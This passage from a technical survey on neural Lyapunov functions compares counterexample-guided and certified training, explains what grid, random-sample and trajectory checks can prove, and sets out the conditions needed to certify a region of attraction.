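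On a disc of radius 500, the loop timed out with 2 neurons and finished in 12 seconds with 50. Both networks can represent every positive definite quadratic in two variables, so the extra neurons helped by making training easier rather than by adding useful functions.

### Solver or PGD search

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos name SMT and mixed-integer solvers as common sources of counterexamples. A mixed-integer solver handles optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as a 0 or 1 for whether a ReLU unit is off or on. If the solver is sound, the loop can end with a proof. Chang and colleagues use dReal, which may return false counterexamples but is reliable when it reports that none exist. Abate and colleagues use Z3, another SMT solver, which is exact for polynomials.

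Solvers often return only one or two counterexamples per round. Training can then overfit to each one, producing a long series of counterexamples close together. Abate and colleagues therefore also train on 20 random states near each counterexample. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses an exact verifier for ReLU networks that returns counterexamples from across the domain. For the decrease condition, the verifier returns only the first violation it finds in each region, so *Hyperlyve* then searches nearby for the worst one.

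A PGD search starts from many random states, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and returns it to the domain if it leaves. The search needs only gradients and runs in large batches on a GPU. Yang and colleagues found that the counterexamples it finds were enough to guide training, so they ran their verifier only afterwards. Verification took 1.1 hours for the quadrotor with full-state feedback. Repeating it after each of 100 training rounds would take more than four days.

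PGD can miss violations. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, longer searches with more restarts often found counterexamples for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, even after prolonged training. Some methods also stop while the search is still finding violations. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains controllers that depend on changing parameters, ends its first stage when the violation rate falls below 1% and the stored set of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. A second stage then refines the candidate.

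Ledesma Martin and Pauli combine the two approaches by running PGD every ten epochs and a mixed-integer solver at the end of each round. They keep the solver's counterexamples in the training set for all later rounds. This seems most practical when there is enough compute to run the solver, because PGD removes the easy violations and the solver finds the ones PGD misses.

### The first neural experiments with controller and V together

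Chang and colleagues reported the following runs. They initialised the controller with LQR and V at random, and used a learning rate of 0.01.

| System | Learning time (s) | Solver time (s) | Initial samples | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 25.5 | 0.6 | 500 | 430 |
| Path following | 36.3 | 0.2 | 500 | 610 |
| Ducted fan | 1,455.16 | 50.84 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Two-link robot | 6,000 | 458.27 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

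The solver took at most 7% of the total time, so learning was the bottleneck. This does not carry over to larger controllers, because the controllers here were linear and the networks for V were small. Even at this scale, Abate and colleagues spent 33.11 of 33.27 seconds on verification for one three-variable system.

Chang and colleagues report regions 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR, but not all four runs support a certificate, and the pendulum result is the soundest. The path-following equations and controller do not share the claimed equilibrium, as the previous section explained. For the ducted fan and the two-link robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the Lyapunov conditions after learning converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The two-link robot's domain has radius 0.5, and the stated training setting excludes a ball of the same radius, which leaves only the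 boundary to check. The final check excluded a smaller ball, of radius 0.1. Yang and colleagues also point to reported errors and reproducibility problems for this method beyond two dimensions.

### Certified training on boxes

Counterexample-guided training can remove every violation that a search finds and still leave a network that is hard to verify, because a verifier must bound the violation over whole boxes of states and those bounds may be loose. Shi and colleagues apply certified training to this problem, which includes the bounds in the loss.

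In the running example, V = x² and dV/dt = −2x² + 2x⁴. On the box [0.4, 0.8], V falls at a rate of at least 0.27. A simple upper bound on dV/dt treats the two terms separately, using the smallest x in the first and the largest in the second. This gives −0.32 + 0.82 = 0.50, which is positive and so doesn't prove that V decreases. Splitting the box into [0.4, 0.6], [0.6, 0.7] and [0.7, 0.8] gives upper bounds of −0.06, −0.24 and −0.16, which prove that V decreases on all three.

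Shi and colleagues apply the same principle with tighter bounds made of linear functions. Their method covers the domain with boxes and computes a guaranteed upper bound on the violation in each. Gradient descent then changes the weights to push those bounds below zero. After each epoch, the program halves every box whose bound is still positive, along whichever dimension gives the lowest loss. A small extra loss term penalizes the violation at the worst state that PGD finds in each box. The final verifier also starts from these boxes, which reduces its work.

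The table compares this method with the counterexample-guided method of Yang and colleagues. Each time cell gives training time, then verification time. Sizes are areas or higher-dimensional volumes, so they are comparable only within a row.

| System | Yang and colleagues: time | Shi and colleagues: time | Size: Yang and colleagues | Size: Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 8.4 min + 33 s | 1.7 min + 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
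| Pendulum, output feedback | 7.3 min + 94 s | 11.8 min + 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.23 |
| Path tracking | 12.4 min + 39 s | 3.3 min + 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Quadrotor | 8.1 min + 1.1 h | 1.5 h + 49 s | 3.29 | 54.39 |
| Quadrotor, output feedback | 7.5 min + 8.9 h | 2.0 h + 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Certified training gave larger regions and faster verification on every system, but training was slower on three of the five. For the quadrotor with full-state feedback, the total time was also longer. Reusing boxes was essential in the hardest case, where verification from scratch had not finished after 12 hours.

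The largest gain is for the output-feedback quadrotor, whose region is 164 times as large as before but still fills only about 0.1% of its eight-dimensional domain. The method also isn't dependable on every system. When Li and colleagues reran it on a cart with a pole to balance, only one of five seeds succeeded.

### How training fails

**Collapse of the sublevel set.** Many losses penalise a rising V only inside a sublevel set, because V does not need to decrease outside it. Training can then reduce the loss by shrinking the set. In the running example, suppose V = kx² and the loss counts violations only where V ≤ 1. Every k above 1 gives zero loss, but at k = 1,000,000 the region is only [−0.001, 0.001]. A sign of this collapse is that the loss falls while the share of random states inside the sublevel set approaches zero.

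Shi and colleagues add a penalty when that share drops below a target, which they set at 60% to 90% for the pendulum and path tracking and 10% for their other systems. The penalty prevents total collapse but does not guarantee the target, since the final regions for the two quadrotors fill about 1% and 0.1% of their domains. Yang and colleagues choose states that the region should cover and add a penalty when V is too high there. Li and colleagues draw training states from both inside and outside the current region, because training only on outside states risks collapse. Random sampling rarely achieves that balance in higher dimensions because the region can be so small. Li and colleagues' final cart-pole region, for example, fills less than 1% of the training domain.

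**Counterexamples can accumulate.** The stored set keeps growing as each search finds new violations, often in the same places. One cause is a condition that no function can satisfy. In the running example, requiring decrease throughout [−2, 2] is impossible because the equilibria at ±1 are always counterexamples. Yang and colleagues saw the same problem with their quadrotors. PGD always found counterexamples when they required decrease over the whole box, but training reached a point where it found none once they required decrease only inside the sublevel set.

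A poor starting point can have the same effect. Li and colleagues tested counterexample-guided training without their first stage, which produces a controller and V that nearly work. On both the cart-pole and the quadrotor, no run passed even a test of simulated trajectories. With the first stage included, every run passed both that test and the PGD search. More rounds of the loop are therefore unlikely to make up for a poor starting point.

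**Dependence on an LQR starting point.** Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn a good controller from random weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that training the controller and V together from a random start often fails to converge, because a random controller may make the closed loop unstable, and an unstable equilibrium has no Lyapunov function. They train in three phases. The controller first imitates LQR for 1,000 epochs, then V trains against that controller, and finally both train together.

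Initialising training from an LQR controller works where linear feedback can stabilise the linearised plant, but it can make the result depend on a controller designed for a small neighbourhood around the equilibrium. An analyst can check for this dependence by repeating training from random weights and from several LQR designs, then comparing success rates and certified regions. A method that works only from one carefully tuned initialisation may need retuning for every new plant.

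## What samples and simulated trajectories can and cannot establish

Suppose that training on dx/dt = −x + x³ produces the candidate V = x² − 0.62x⁴, and an analyst checks it at ±0.15, ±0.25 and so on up to ±0.85. V decreases at all sixteen states but increases wherever |x| is between 0.898 and 1, so the claim that V decreases throughout 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9 is false. The check also provides no information about states beyond the samples, such as 1.5, from which the system diverges. Samples can give a proof when combined with a limit on how fast dV/dt can change between states, or a probability when the states are chosen by a known random procedure.

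### When a grid of samples amounts to a proof

Write q(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) for the rate dV/dt at the state x. The function q has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose that every state in the domain lies within a distance h of some sample. Then for any state x, with nearest sample xᵢ,

q(x) ≤ q(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ q(xᵢ) + Lh.

If q(xᵢ) < −Lh at every sample, the right-hand side is negative, so V decreases at every state in the domain. Sampled values that are negative but above −Lh do not guarantee this.

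For V = x² in the running example, q(x) = −2x² + 2x⁴ and its slope is −4x + 8x³. On 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9, q is steepest at |x| = 0.9, which gives L ≈ 2.23. V decreases most slowly at |x| = 0.1, where q = −0.0198. The distance h must therefore be below 0.0198/2.23, or about 0.0089. Samples can be 2h apart, so about 100 of them cover the range from −0.9 to 0.9.

With the same spacing in six dimensions, the grid has about 100⁶ = 10¹² points. This is too few if h is a Euclidean distance, because the corners of a six-dimensional cell are √6 times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces are. Bringing the corners within h requires dividing the spacing by √6, which multiplies the number of points by (√6)⁶ = 216.

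The same test also rejects the flawed candidate above. With L about 1.10 and h = 0.05, every sampled value must be below −0.055. The test fails at ±0.85, where the value is only −0.042. It also fails at ±0.15, where the value is −0.043, even though V decreases at every nearby state. A failure can therefore mean either that V is flawed or that the grid is too coarse.

The constant L needs its own proof, because the steepest slope observed between samples is itself only a sampled value. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) derives a bound by multiplying the largest magnitude of ∇V by the Lipschitz constant of f, then adding the Lipschitz constant of ∇V times the largest magnitude of f. In the running example, this gives 1.8 × 1.43 + 2 × 0.385 ≈ 3.34. The bound is about 1.5 times the true value because it combines worst cases that occur at different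 states. In six dimensions, a grid based on this bound needs about 11 times as many points as one based on the true value.

The margin also vanishes near the equilibrium. Both ∇V and f approach zero there, so q shrinks roughly with the square of the distance, while L is fixed by the steepest part of the domain. Reducing the excluded neighbourhood from |x| < 0.1 to |x| < 0.01 weakens the smallest decrease to −0.0002 and raises the number of samples needed from about 100 to 10,000. A grid that becomes finer towards the origin needs far fewer samples, because q is also flatter there. Four extra samples on each side of the origin would cover the states with |x| between 0.01 and 0.1. But no finite grid can extend the check all the way to the origin, because q is zero there.

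Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, used the discrete-time version of this test on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque and a fixed LQR controller. Their V is the squared length of a network's output, and the network's structure makes that output zero only at the origin, so they only had to check the decrease condition. They required V(next state) − V(state) < −Lτ at every grid point, where τ measures how densely the points cover the domain. They checked the points in order of increasing V, and the level reached before the first failure defines a sublevel set that passes the test.

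After 18 rounds of retraining and checking, that set covered most of the true basin. It was larger than the sets from an LQR quadratic and a degree-six sum-of-squares polynomial, although the polynomial was designed without the torque limit. Richards and colleagues estimated the true basin by simulating from every grid state, so the coverage is an estimate even where the grid test is sound.

The decrease condition tended to fail near the origin during training. To counter this, Richards and colleagues weighted violations by 1,000 and divided each one by V(x), so that states with small V counted more. They suggest adaptive grids or formal verifiers for neural networks in higher dimensions.

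### What a failure rate covers

Random sampling avoids the computation a grid requires but supports a weaker claim. Suppose an analyst fixes V, draws N independent states from some distribution and finds no violation. If a fraction p of the distribution violates the condition, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N, which is 0.3% for 1,000 draws and three in a million for a million draws. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions. It does require V to be fixed before the draws, so samples that guided the training do not count toward N.

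The flawed candidate V = x² − 0.62x⁴ fails at 0.22% of states sampled uniformly from [−0.9, 0.9], so it passes a test of 1,000 draws about 11% of the time. When it passes, the conclusion that the failure probability p is below 0.3% is correct, but V still isn't a Lyapunov function on that interval. If the draws come from a normal distribution centered at the origin with standard deviation 0.3, the probability of drawing a failing state is only 0.006%. The failure rate depends on both V and the sampling distribution, and a machine in use may visit states in quite different proportions from those in the test.

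Uniform sampling can also largely miss a small region that matters. In six dimensions, a ball with the same centre as a ball-shaped domain and one tenth its width has one millionth of its volume. A million uniform draws would put one sample in the smaller ball on average, yet every trajectory that converges to the centre has to enter it.

In *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of this type for robot motions learned from demonstrations. Alongside V, they train a barrier function, whose sign separates safe states from unsafe ones. They apply conformal prediction, which turns scores on fresh data into a probability statement. Each state's score is its worst violation of five conditions, two for V and three for the barrier. They accept the candidate if a high quantile of the scores is zero or less,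 so a few test states may violate the conditions.

Their theorem guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − β over the draw of the test states, that one new state from the same distribution scores no higher than that quantile with probability at least 1 − ε. When the quantile is zero or less, a state with such a score meets all five conditions. Binny and colleagues set both 1 − β and 1 − ε to at least 0.99. By the calculation above, 459 states with no failures would be enough for this. Their two-dimensional workspace is a square of side 2, so under uniform sampling the remaining 1% could be a 0.2 by 0.2 patch.

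Lyapunov's theorem requires the decrease condition to hold at every state, so convergence does not follow if it holds at only 99% of them. Binny and colleagues acknowledge that their region of attraction remains unknown, and they contrast their statistical guarantee of local stability with the absolute, global guarantee of an earlier polynomial-based method.

Other methods sample whole trajectories instead of single states. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020), Boffi, Tu and colleagues bound the probability that a new trajectory violates the certificate's condition at any time, assuming its initial state is drawn from the same distribution as those in the training data. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to k/N, where k is the number of parameters in V and N is the number of training trajectories.

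One experiment used a simulated four-legged robot recovering from a random push. V was trained on 50,000 trajectories and checked on 10,000 new ones. A trajectory counted as a failure if V did not decrease as required at one or more of 199 steps. Over 30 trials, the median 99%-confidence upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11%. It rose to 1.99% when the check used a held-out tenth of the training data instead of a separate test set. These percentages do not measure how often the robot falls over, since it may recover even if V rises at some step.

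Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, also sample trajectories, but for properties with a deadline, such as reaching a goal set within T steps. Their bound depends on how many training trajectories are enough to reproduce the learned certificate, which is known only after training. The bound scales well with the dimension of the system. The probability again refers to a new trajectory whose starting state comes from the same distribution, and the bound doesn't cover what happens after step T.

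Scenario optimisation replaces a constraint at every state with the same constraint at N random states, and then bounds the chance that a new state breaks it. *RKHS method for computing Koopman-based Lyapunov functions* (2026) uses a version for nonconvex problems to check a candidate V. Cunis (2023), in *Probabilistic Region-of-Attraction Estimation with Scenario Optimization and Converse Theorems*, estimates the region directly by fitting a polynomial to simulated trajectories and taking a sublevel set. For a convex fit with d coefficients, a sufficient number of samples is

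N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/δ) + d),

where δ is the chance of an unlucky set of samples. With ε = δ = 0.01, a polynomial of degree four needs about 3,100 samples in two variables and 34,000 in six. This is far below the cost of a grid.

Cunis describes the aim as limiting the chance that a point in the estimate lies outside the target set. In the formal definition, ε instead limits the chance that a point drawn from outside the target set falls in the estimate. Suppose the true basin fills 1% of the domain, and the estimate contains all of it plus 1% of the rest. With uniform sampling, this estimate meets the definition with ε = 1%, but about half of its states do not converge.

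Under stronger assumptions, a failure rate can imply a result about every state. If the starting states whose trajectories fail occupy a small enough volume, each lies close to a starting state whose trajectory passes. Boffi and colleagues assume that nearby trajectories stay close together and that V and f are smooth. They then prove that V decreases outside a ball around the origin along trajectories that start far enough inside the sampled set.

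In an example from Boffi and colleagues, the number of trajectories needed grows like r^(−2n), where r is the radius of the ball and n is the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, halving the radius multiplies that number by 2¹² = 4,096. They say that exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable without more structure. Sampling therefore avoids the exponential growth of the grid only when a probabilistic guarantee is enough.

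### Estimating the worst violation

Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, aim at a different quantity, the largest value of dV/dt anywhere in a sublevel set. If that maximum is negative, V decreases at every state. They estimate it with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in random samples much as the bell curve describes averages. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove a smaller sublevel set around the origin, where a separate local analysis has already proved the decrease condition.
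2. Start many searches at random states in the remaining shell. Each one climbs towards larger dV/dt, with random noise added at every step.
3. Group the final values into blocks and keep only the largest value from each block.
4. Fit an extreme value distribution with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. When ξ is negative, the distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, which serves as the estimate of the true maximum.
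5. Refit the distribution to resampled data to get an upper confidence bound on that endpoint. Accept the sublevel set if the bound is negative and the data pass a goodness-of-fit test.

A 99% confidence level means that, if the assumptions hold, the bound should lie above the true maximum in at least 99% of repeated runs of this procedure. The theory assumes that the searches have settled into their long-run distribution, that the blocks are large enough for the limiting distribution to apply, and that dV/dt has no plateau and either a single highest point with a regular shape or a few similar ones. If every search misses a narrow peak, the fitted endpoint does not reflect it, and the fit can still be good. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call their result a conditional statistical certificate.

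The extrapolation also becomes more sensitive to small errors in ξ as the dimension n grows. For an ordinary rounded peak, their theory gives ξ = −2/n. In two dimensions the endpoint is then μ + σ, a short distance beyond the data. In 500 dimensions ξ is −0.004 and the endpoint is μ + 250σ. A fit that returned −0.008 instead would halve the endpoint's distance from μ.

On a Van der Pol oscillator with a known basin, sum-of-squares programming certified 95% of the basin's area. With the same polynomial V, SCORE accepted 83% at 99% confidence, so its estimate was conservative in this test. It accepted 37% with a simpler V that Zanotta and colleagues trained themselves.

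SCORE also handled a system with 500 state variables within ten minutes, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. Under the same time limit, sum-of-squares programming reached 20 variables, and neural candidates checked by SMT solvers reached between 2 and 10. However, the 500-variable system was linear, and for linear systems the matrix equation AᵀP + PA = −Q already yields a Lyapunov function that is valid everywhere. The experiment therefore shows that SCORE is fast on a problem that did not need statistical methods. A large nonlinear system would be a better test.

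### Simulated trajectories test something else

Simulating the closed loop from many starting states is the most direct check on a controller, and it needs no V. But a simulation has to stop, and it may stop before it shows whether the trajectory converges. In the running example, trajectories from 0.999999 and 1.000001 reach about 0.979 and 1.023 after five units of time. The first later converges, and the second escapes to infinity at about t = 6.6.

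For discrete-time systems, Cunis handles this problem with a small ball around the origin from which convergence is already certain. The method adds up the squared distances from the origin over p + 1 simulated states. If the total is below (p + 1)r², where r is the ball's radius, at least one state must lie inside the ball, so the trajectory converges. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, though a longer simulation may establish convergence.

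A trajectory that converges does not show that V decreases along it. In the running example, every trajectory that starts between 0.898 and 0.9 converges to the origin, although V = x² − 0.62x⁴ rises along the trajectory in that interval. V can also decrease while the state escapes to infinity, as V = x²e^(−x²) does in the first section. Simulation tests the controller from the chosen starting states, whereas the decrease condition tests whether this particular V can be used in a proof.

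In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li and colleagues report formal proof separately from the results of search and simulation. A run passes the formal check if a verifier proves that V decreases between an inner and an outer level and that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the domain. It passes the PGD check if a strong search by projected gradient descent finds no counterexample to the same conditions. It passes the trajectory check if simulations from random states below the outer level all reach the equilibrium. The table shows the share of runs that passed each check, with and without the second training stage, which trains on counterexamples.

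| System | Training | Trajectories | PGD search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart-pole | Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor | First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | Both stages | 100% | 100% | None obtained |

After the first stage, the controllers worked from every sampled start on both systems, but none of the candidates satisfied the Lyapunov conditions. Simulations alone would not have revealed this. For the planar quadrotor in the last row, the search found no violation, but the verifier could not prove the full conditions in six dimensions.

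The contrast is sharpest for the quadrotor with 12 state variables. PGD searches kept finding counterexamples, but all of the more than 10⁶ trajectories that Li and colleagues simulated from the candidate's sublevel set converged. They report a mean volume of 1.17 × 10⁹ for this region and mark it as confirmed only by trajectories, so it is an estimate rather than a certified region.

If those starts were independent and uniform, a million successes would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than three starts in a million fail. On statistical grounds alone, the simulations still cannot rule out failures throughout a copy of the region shrunk to about a third of its width in every direction, because in 12 dimensions that copy has only about two millionths of the region's volume.

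Sampling can mislead about small sets in the same way. Li and colleagues exclude a small sublevel set around the equilibrium and estimate its volume from 50 million random points. For three systems with six state variables, no point landed in the set, and they list its volume as zero. By the 3/N rule, a set 6% as wide as the domain in every direction could still contain none of the points. For the planar quadrotor, whose horizontal position ranges over ±12 metres, such a set would include position errors of up to about 0.75 metres on either side.

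Liu and colleagues explain how trajectories can converge even though V sometimes rises. In a shell between two levels of V, they assume that V falls at or above a minimum rate except on a "bad" set. Because dV/dt cannot change abruptly, any state where V rises is surrounded by a small ball of bad states. This ball moves with the trajectory, and a small bad set can contain it only briefly, so any rise in V is brief.

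It can be proved that trajectories starting slightly inside the outer level stay in the shell or below it and end up near the inner level, provided that each connected piece of the bad set is small enough and any rise in V is slow enough. In addition, f must not be zero anywhere in the shell, since a trajectory could otherwise stop there. Random sampling can bound the volume of the bad set, so a sampled failure rate can be used to show convergence. This requires proved constants for V and f, and the conclusion holds only at the confidence level of the sampling.

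Another response is to stop requiring V to decrease at every step. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses a condition that weighs the values of V over several future steps, so V can rise for a while as long as it falls overall. The method starts from a trained controller's value function, which estimates the controller's long-term cost, and learns a correction together with the weights. More controllers can meet this looser condition, but checking it at sampled states still doesn't establish that it holds between them.

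## The conditions that make a set a certified region of attraction

Proving that V decreases throughout a box is not enough to certify the box, because trajectories may leave it and the proof does not cover states outside. A certified region also needs a condition that keeps its trajectories inside the box.

### A box that trajectories leave

Take the system

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.1x₂

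with V = x₁² + x₂² on the box [−1, 1]². The x₁x₂ terms cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −0.2V, so V falls everywhere in the box except at the origin. Trajectories spiral clockwise towards the origin.

The trajectory from (0.9, 0.9) leaves the box after 0.14 units of time, at about (1, 0.76). It crosses the x₁-axis near 1.18 and re-enters the box at about (1, −0.51). V decreases the whole time. The starting point is 1.27 from the origin, so the state can leave the box while moving closer to the origin.

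This trajectory returns to the box only because the same equations hold outside it. The proof would still be valid if the equations changed at the edge and every trajectory that crossed it went to infinity.

The standard remedy is to keep only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the domain. Here that is the disc of radius 1, which has 79% of the box's area. For a general V, the analyst finds the smallest value of V on the edge of the domain and certifies the states in the domain where V is lower. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) also requires that the sublevel set not touch the edge.

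This requirement is easy to overlook. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos include it in their corollary, which requires sublevel sets to be compact, but omit it from the theorem behind their training loss. That theorem concerns the set of states x in a domain such that V decreases at every nonzero state y in the domain with V(y) ≤ V(x). In the example above, every state in the box meets this condition, so the theorem would imply that the whole box is forward-invariant, which is false. The omission does not matter as long as the sublevel set stays away from the edge.

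A box in state space is rarely forward-invariant for a mechanical system. If the state includes a joint's angle and velocity, any positive velocity at the largest allowed angle carries the state out of the box, whatever the controller does.

### Jumping over the edge in discrete time

In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the edge of the domain. Take V = x²e^(−x²) on [−1, 1] and a switching controller that gives x(t+1) = x/2 when |x| < 0.5 and x(t+1) = 6x otherwise. V decreases at every nonzero state in the interval. The smallest value of V on the edge is 0.37, so the standard remedy of keeping only the states in the domain where V is below that value would certify every state between −1 and 1. But the state 0.5 jumps to 3, where V is 0.001, and then to 18.

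If the closed loop is continuous and the sublevel set is connected, the state cannot jump across the region's edge in one step. A continuous map sends a connected set containing the equilibrium to another such set, which cannot lie on both sides of the edge without meeting it. But a switching controller can make the closed loop discontinuous, and a neural V can have disconnected sublevel sets. Yang and colleagues note that the older method does not guarantee invariance, and they check directly where the next state lands.

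### Requiring decrease only inside the sublevel set

Let B be the box, x⁺ the state that follows x, and κ a fixed number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues require that every state x in B satisfy at least one of two conditions:

- V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ is in B, or
- V(x) ≥ ρ.

The certified region S is the set of states in B where V < ρ. A state x in S fails the second condition, so it must meet the first, which means its successor is in B and has a V of at most (1 − κ)V(x). This is below ρ, so the successor is also in S, and the same argument applies at every later step. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it tends to zero. Since V is continuous and positive everywhere in the closed box except at x*, the state converges to x*.

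Many verifiers accept a box as their domain but not a region whose shape depends on V, so the second condition lets the verifier work through the whole box while ignoring V's behaviour outside S. If the requirement holds for one value of ρ, it also holds for every smaller value, so the analyst can find the largest workable ρ by bisection.

S can also extend to the edge of the box. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with the two-dimensional plant x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the controller u = −x and V = x₁² + x₂². Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and V by 0.81, so the decrease condition holds with κ = 0.1, and no state leaves [−1, 1]². Any ρ above 2 then certifies the entire box. The standard remedy would again keep only the largest disc inside the box, which covers 79% of its area, although the corners are also safe. The loss grows with dimension. For the same plant and controller, the largest ball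 fills 8% of the box in six dimensions and 1.6% in eight.

Yang and colleagues applied the new condition to networks trained with the code of an earlier discrete-time method by Wu and colleagues (2023), to separate the condition's effect from that of better training. With the same controller and V, the new condition certified a larger region for both a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle. The new regions met the edge of the box along whole stretches, whereas the old ones touched it at a single point.

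The planar quadrotor benefited most. Its box allows position errors of up to 0.75 metres, tilts of up to 90° and speeds of up to 4 metres per second. When Yang and colleagues required decrease throughout this box, PGD search always found counterexamples (see the section on training). They attribute this to the box being larger than any region that V could certify, which is consistent with the volumes involved. The box has a volume of about 2,700, whereas the region certified with the new condition has a volume of 3.29, according to Shi and colleagues. The old condition therefore required decrease over roughly 800 times as much volume as the certificate needed.

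The new condition also worked for the quadrotor with a lidar sensor. Yang and colleagues describe their pendulum and quadrotor results as the first formal neural certificates for output feedback.

### The continuous-time version

In continuous time there is no next state to check, so the direction of motion at the edge takes its place. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, by Li and colleagues, uses two levels c₁ < c₂ and a bounded domain Ω, and requires that

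- ∇V·f < 0 at every state in Ω where c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and
- f·n < 0 at every state on the edge of Ω where V ≤ c₂, where n is the normal pointing out of Ω.

A trajectory that starts in Ω with V ≤ c₂ stays in that set, because the motion points inwards at the edge of Ω and V is decreasing at the level V = c₂. Between the levels c₁ and c₂, V falls at a rate of at least some fixed m > 0. The trajectory therefore reaches the set V ≤ c₁ within a time of (c₂ − c₁)/m, and it cannot leave again because V is also decreasing at the level V = c₁.

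The theorem's formula leaves out states where V equals c₁, although the explanation below it includes them. The formula should include them too, because if V stopped decreasing at c₁, a trajectory could approach the inner set forever without entering it.

In the spiral example, the edge condition allows the outer level to rise from 1 to just under 1.01, which increases the certified share of the box from 78.5% to 79.3%. On the right-hand side of the box, x₁ changes at the rate −0.1 + x₂, so the motion points inwards only where x₂ < 0.1. All states on that side with V below 1.01 satisfy this, and the other three sides behave in the same way. The gain is small because trajectories leave through most of the rest of the edge.

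The theorem proves that trajectories enter a small inner set and stay there, but not that they converge to x*. In the running example, the faulty controller that always outputs 0.1 still meets both conditions for V = x² with c₁ = 0.0121, c₂ = 0.49 and the domain [−0.7, 0.7]. Its trajectories settle at 0.101, which is in the inner set, instead of at 0.

Li and colleagues need an inner set because their V is the output of a sigmoid, which is never exactly zero, so V(x*) = 0 cannot hold. They consider entry into a small enough set sufficient for most practical purposes, and report that the inner set fills less than 0.1% of the region in every system. But a set that fills a small share of the region can still be wide. For the pendulum with the stronger motor, the share is 0.012%, but the set has an area of 0.36. A disc of that area would have a radius of 0.34, which corresponds to a tilt of 19°.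 For the cart-pole, the share is 0.003%, but a four-dimensional ball of the same volume would have a radius of 0.24. Whether such a set is small enough depends on the machine, so a certificate should state the set's extent along each coordinate.

The band can also be very thin. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved the conditions only between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. No trajectory can leave the set V ≤ 0.2 without crossing that band, so the set is forward-invariant, meaning that a quadrotor that starts in it stays in it. The proof does not show that the quadrotor gets any closer to hovering.

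### What an excluded neighbourhood leaves unproved

Most methods exclude a ball or a box around the equilibrium instead of a sublevel set. Suppose V decreases everywhere in a certified sublevel set except in a ball of radius r. In continuous time, every trajectory from that set reaches the ball but may leave it again. V can then rise no higher than its largest value on the ball. Trajectories therefore end up in the smallest sublevel set that covers the ball, provided that this set is inside the certified one.

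That sublevel set can be much larger than the ball. One example is V = x₁² + 2500x₂², which works for one system on a disc of radius 100, as mentioned in the section on training. If a solver skipped a ball of radius 0.1, V could be as high as 25 on that ball, and the set V ≤ 25 extends to x₁ = ±5. Reporting only the exclusion radius of 0.1 would therefore leave out possible excursions 50 times as large.

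The gap is more serious in discrete time, because a step that starts inside the excluded set is unchecked and could land anywhere. Li and colleagues say that Yang and colleagues exclude a rectangle near the origin. If so, the verified conditions imply that trajectories reach the rectangle, but proving convergence to x* requires a separate argument for the states inside it.

### Closing the gap with a quadratic function

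A quadratic function from linearisation can supply that argument in continuous time. As in the first section, write f(x) = Ax + g(x) and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. Along trajectories, xᵀPx changes at the rate

−xᵀQx + 2xᵀPg(x).

The first term is at most −λ‖x‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Q. The quadratic therefore decreases on the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ c if 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² there for some r < λ. This inequality is hard for a solver to check because both sides are zero at the origin.

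Liu and colleagues replace it with a stronger one that leaves a margin. Let Dg be the matrix of partial derivatives of g, which is also zero at the origin. By the mean value theorem, it is enough to show that

2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r

throughout the ellipsoid. At the origin this becomes 0 ≤ r, which holds with room to spare, so the solver can check every state without an exclusion.

In the running example, Q = 1 gives P = ½, and g = x³ gives Dg = 3x². The condition becomes 3x² ≤ r, which holds for |x| ≤ 0.577 when r = 0.9999. This certifies convergence to 0 itself, but the interval is only 58% as wide as the true basin. For a Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, Liu and colleagues verified an ellipse that extends 0.40 from the origin in its narrowest direction and 0.65 in its widest.

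They then join this ellipsoid to a neural function W, which covers the larger region. The solver has to prove two statements over the domain:

- wherever c₁ ≤ W ≤ c₂, W falls at a rate of at least some ε > 0, and
- every state with W ≤ c₁ lies inside the ellipsoid.

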